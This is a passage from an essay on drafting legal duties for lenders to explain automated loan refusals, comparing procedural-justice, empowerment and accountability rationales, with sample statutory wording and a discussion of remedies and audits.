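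Each rationale suggests a different trigger for the duty to explain. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that the predecessor of the GDPR's rule on fully automated decisions "remained a dead letter". Górski points out that the EU's newer Consumer Credit Directive sets a lower bar, since it applies whenever assessing an applicant involves automated processing. Procedural justice gives little reason for either limit, because a loan officer's hunch needs explaining as much as a score does. Its natural trigger is a serious refusal, whether by a person or an automated system. Under empowerment, bad terms would also trigger the duty, such as a high interest rate that the applicant could contest. Under accountability, the duty should begin when the lender adopts the model, before any applicant is refused.

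The drafter could also require explanations only when people ask for them. Convention 108, a European data protection treaty, gives people the reasoning behind a result on request. This saves work, but the applicants who most need help may be the least likely to ask. If an explanation is a way of showing respect, it is also a little odd to make people request it.

### Descriptions and justifications

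Under procedural justice, the applicant needs an outcome explanation and a sentence on why the main factor counts. Under empowerment, the applicant needs the data on file and some realistic options. Under accountability, the lender has to give a development explanation and figures for its results. Pamuk lists five things someone could justify: the individual decision, the rule, the goal, the way developers trained the model, and the system's effects on society. Pamuk would concentrate on the last three, which explanation techniques leave out.

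Recent proposals would include some of this in what decision subjects receive. Kolářová and Schmude give three arguments for doing so, which match the three rationales fairly well. They argue that people want to know why a result is right, that a justification helps them decide whether to accept or contest it, and that having to write one makes developers think about who will answer for the system. They want a justification to state the values behind the system, include more than one viewpoint, invite challenge, and suit the relationship between the institution and the reader.

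Kolářová and Schmude designed two sample texts for the Austrian employment agency's planned rating system. One sets out arguments for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm jobseekers, which a jobseeker could use to prepare a complaint. The other lists the ethical principles that the institution says guided the system. This list is weaker, since nearly any institution can write a flattering one, and Kolářová and Schmude suggest adding a sheet on whether the system follows the principles. They warn that justifications without factual explanations can satisfy readers who still don't know the truth.

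Tajouri and colleagues distinguish four ways to justify a decision: by appeal to scientific accuracy, to legal or moral norms, to values the institution shares with the person, or to the outcome of a real exchange of arguments. They allow an institution to cite a norm that played no part in designing the system. Anyone drafting a duty to explain has to decide whether to permit this. A regulator might accept it, since a rule can be defensible for reasons nobody had at the time. The argument from respect excludes it, at least when the lender presents the norm as its reason for refusing the applicant.

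For Tajouri and colleagues, a justification succeeds when the recipient finds the decision legitimate after reasoned deliberation. Writing that test into law would be risky, because lenders would mostly learn which reasons applicants will accept, whether or not those reasons are good. A safer test is whether the reasons are true, relevant and open to challenge.

Górski thinks the law should require a legal justification as well as a technical explanation, and compares a lender that uses a score to a judge who relies on an expert witness. The judge can't justify a ruling just by reporting that an expert decided the matter, and the lender should not be able to answer an applicant just by citing the score.

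How faithful an explanation must be also depends on the rationale. For empowerment, approximate advice may be good enough if it works. Kothari and colleagues tested a popular tool for generating advice and found that, for one home-equity model, it gave 42 percent of refused applicants changes that were impossible to make. Accountability requires the truth about the rule and its results. Respect requires the lender's actual reasons, which a technique that approximates an opaque model's workings may not supply. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, think such after-the-fact explanations have very little value to policymakers. They would rather have legislators choose openly between a model people can follow and one that may be more accurate.

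### What can override the duty

If the lender owes its reasons to the applicant, the applicant can presumably waive the right to hear them, just as people can release others from promises. The drafter should still ban waivers in the application form, or every lender will include one. Kolářová and Schmude point to cookie notices, which lead people to give up their rights because exercising them is too much trouble. If the duty is based on accountability, the lender owes it to the public, so the applicant can't waive it.

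The duties' costs depend differently on a lender's size. Suppose a letter costs $2 and a yearly audit costs $150,000. The audit adds $1.50 per refusal for a lender that refuses 100,000 people a year, but $150 for one that refuses 1,000. An accountability duty may therefore need an exemption for small lenders, while a duty to send short letters does not.

Giving a rejected applicant a real answer costs more than $2. A single department at a French university may receive 500 to 1,000 appeals a year, and Tajouri and colleagues report that universities often send standard replies. The ministry can explain that its matching algorithm is sound and lawful, but applicants with good records want to know why merit didn't get them a place. If respect requires a proper conversation with each applicant, universities can't afford it, but they can afford to give a true reason and have someone read the replies.

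Trade secrets are mainly an obstacle to giving applicants the full formula. According to Górski, European courts have generally let companies withhold exact formulas and source code from the people they score, but have required them to give more general information. The AI Act allows supervisory authorities to see the code, so secrecy is a poor excuse under the accountability rationale. It is also seldom relevant to a two-sentence letter.

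The choice is harder when an opaque model is more accurate. Since one unexplained refusal is probably a small wrong, procedural justice gives only a weak reason to ban such a model, though it gives a strong reason to prefer the clearer of two models that perform equally well. Under empowerment, the answer depends on whether the accurate model leaves people anything they can do about a decision. Accountability may even be a reason to choose the opaque model if its results are better.

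### Remedies and signs of failure

When the lender breaks a procedural duty, the obvious remedy is to give the reasons late, with an apology and perhaps a small payment, but the bankrupt applicant should still not get the loan. When it breaks an empowerment duty, it should correct the file, make a new decision, and compensate the applicant if they lost a house in the meantime. When it breaks an accountability duty, the remedy has to include an order to change the rule and a review of the people the rule has already affected.

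A regulator could check whether the duty is working by counting how many errors applicants corrected and how many applicants followed the lender's advice and later qualified. An empowerment duty would be failing if hardly anyone used the information, and an accountability duty would be failing if lenders filed their reports and never had to change anything.

A regulator needs other evidence to assess procedural justice. It could compare the letters with the factors that drove the decisions, test whether readers understand the letters, and check whether anyone deals with replies. It should also compare explanations across groups, because *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that models may provide less informative explanations for minority groups. Applicants' ratings of fairness would be weak evidence, because the person who believed the false letter about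 income would rate it highly.

### Three duties for one lender

A duty based on procedural justice might read:

> When the lender refuses a loan, it must tell the applicant, in its own name and in plain words, the reasons it acted on and why they matter. It must consider any reply.

One based on empowerment:

> When the lender refuses a loan, it must show the applicant the facts it used, correct any mistakes and decide again. It must name realistic changes that would lead to approval, and honour that advice for a year. It does not have to write to an applicant who could not use the information.

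And one based on accountability:

The lender must record why it adopted each rule and what alternatives it tested. Each year it must report its results for different groups to the regulator and publish a summary with its reasons. It must withdraw any rule that the regulator finds unjustified.

The applicant with 80 points would learn different things under each duty. Under the procedural duty, the lender would write that the missed payment counted most, and that it counts missed payments because people who miss one are more likely to default. It might leave out the address, which counted least. Under the empowerment duty, the lender would list an income of $40,000, three years at the address and one missed payment. It would add that $10,000 more income or two more years would be enough, and that it will approve the loan at once if the payment did arrive on time. It would not have to say why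 any of this matters. Under the accountability duty, the applicant would get no letter, but could read in the published summary that the lender had considered dropping the address rule and why it kept the rule.

Each duty has a gap. A lender could comply with the procedural duty for years without discovering that it refuses one group too often. The empowerment duty leaves out the bankrupt applicant, and the accountability duty does not promptly help someone whose file is wrong.

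### Combining them

The lender could owe all three duties, much as Kaminski would combine individual rights with regulation of whole systems. The combination covers all six applications, but the last clause of the empowerment duty would have to be dropped. The duties also support one another, because applicants who dispute their data show the regulator where to look, and the regulator can check letters against the lender's records. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* adds that having to reveal information gives organisations a reason to understand and test their own systems.

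However, the parts require different amounts of detail. An auditor may need thousands of test results, but an applicant would be unlikely to find the sentence about the missed payment among them. Górski concludes that no single explanation can suit developers, auditors and customers. The usual solution is to explain in layers: a short letter for the applicant, the file on request and full records for the regulator.

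Layered explanations create a new problem, because the documents may give different reasons for the same decision. Tajouri and colleagues give sample explanations of a refused loan in which the applicant's version cites a missed credit card payment and a low income, while the auditors' version emphasizes the size of the requested loan relative to the applicant's debts. These are only illustrations, but a real lender could produce the same mismatch, and each reader would see only one version. The law should therefore require the short letter to summarize the full record fairly, and have someone check a sample.

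The letter also has to serve two purposes. In one of Cheon and colleagues' examples from real credit data, a standard method picked out four factors, none of which would have helped the applicant if changed. Only changes to monthly income and the number of credit lines could have reversed the result. Both lists may be accurate, so the lender should give both under separate headings, "what counted against you" and "what you could change". If there is room for only one list, the drafter still has to choose between the rationales.

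Kolářová and Schmude expect good justifications to make unfavourable decisions easier to accept, which is welcome when the decision is right. But this can create a subtler conflict, because regulators learn about bad rules partly from complaints, and a lender that explains its decisions well may get fewer complaints about a bad rule. Audits on a fixed schedule would help because they don't depend on complaints.

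### Vague duties and duties that lapse

The draft duties suggest that Selbst and Barocas were too pessimistic about how much guidance the inherent value of explanation can give. Procedural justice determines who should write the explanation and to whom, and it requires that the reasons be true and that the applicant be able to answer them. It doesn't determine how serious a refusal must be to require an explanation, how much detail is enough, or how much money or accuracy is worth giving up to provide one.

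The other rationales also leave questions open, such as how many options to list or how often to audit, but a regulator can answer many of these by experiment. For example, it could have the lender offer three suggestions to half of its refused applicants and one to the rest, then count how many in each half later qualify. No experiment could establish how many wrongful refusals to accept for the sake of a truthful letter, and to that extent Selbst and Barocas were right.

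But a duty judged by its results lasts only until something else gets better results. Suppose the lender hires reviewers who catch nearly every error, and sends each refused applicant an offer on the day they qualify. Its letters would then be almost pointless under the empowerment rationale. If outcome audits reliably caught discrimination, the regulator wouldn't need the letters either. Karlan and Kugelberg already doubt that explanations are the best way to secure such benefits. Applicants would be better off, so someone who wanted explanations only for their results should welcome these replacements, even though the bankrupt applicant would still be refused without a reason.

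This risk is easy to exaggerate, because nobody has reviewers that good and even a drafter who cares only about results has reason to keep the letters as a backup. When American regulators dropped the effects test for credit discrimination in 2026, lenders still had to give their reasons. But backups are tempting to cut, and Cheon and colleagues' suggestion shows how easily concern for applicants' interests can become an argument for telling some of them nothing.

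A drafter can deal with both problems by making the duty to send a short, true letter permanent and requiring a review of the rules on advice, testing and audits every five years. The duty could be permanent because the reason for it doesn't depend on whether other measures work. The reviews would let the regulator replace rules that are no longer useful.
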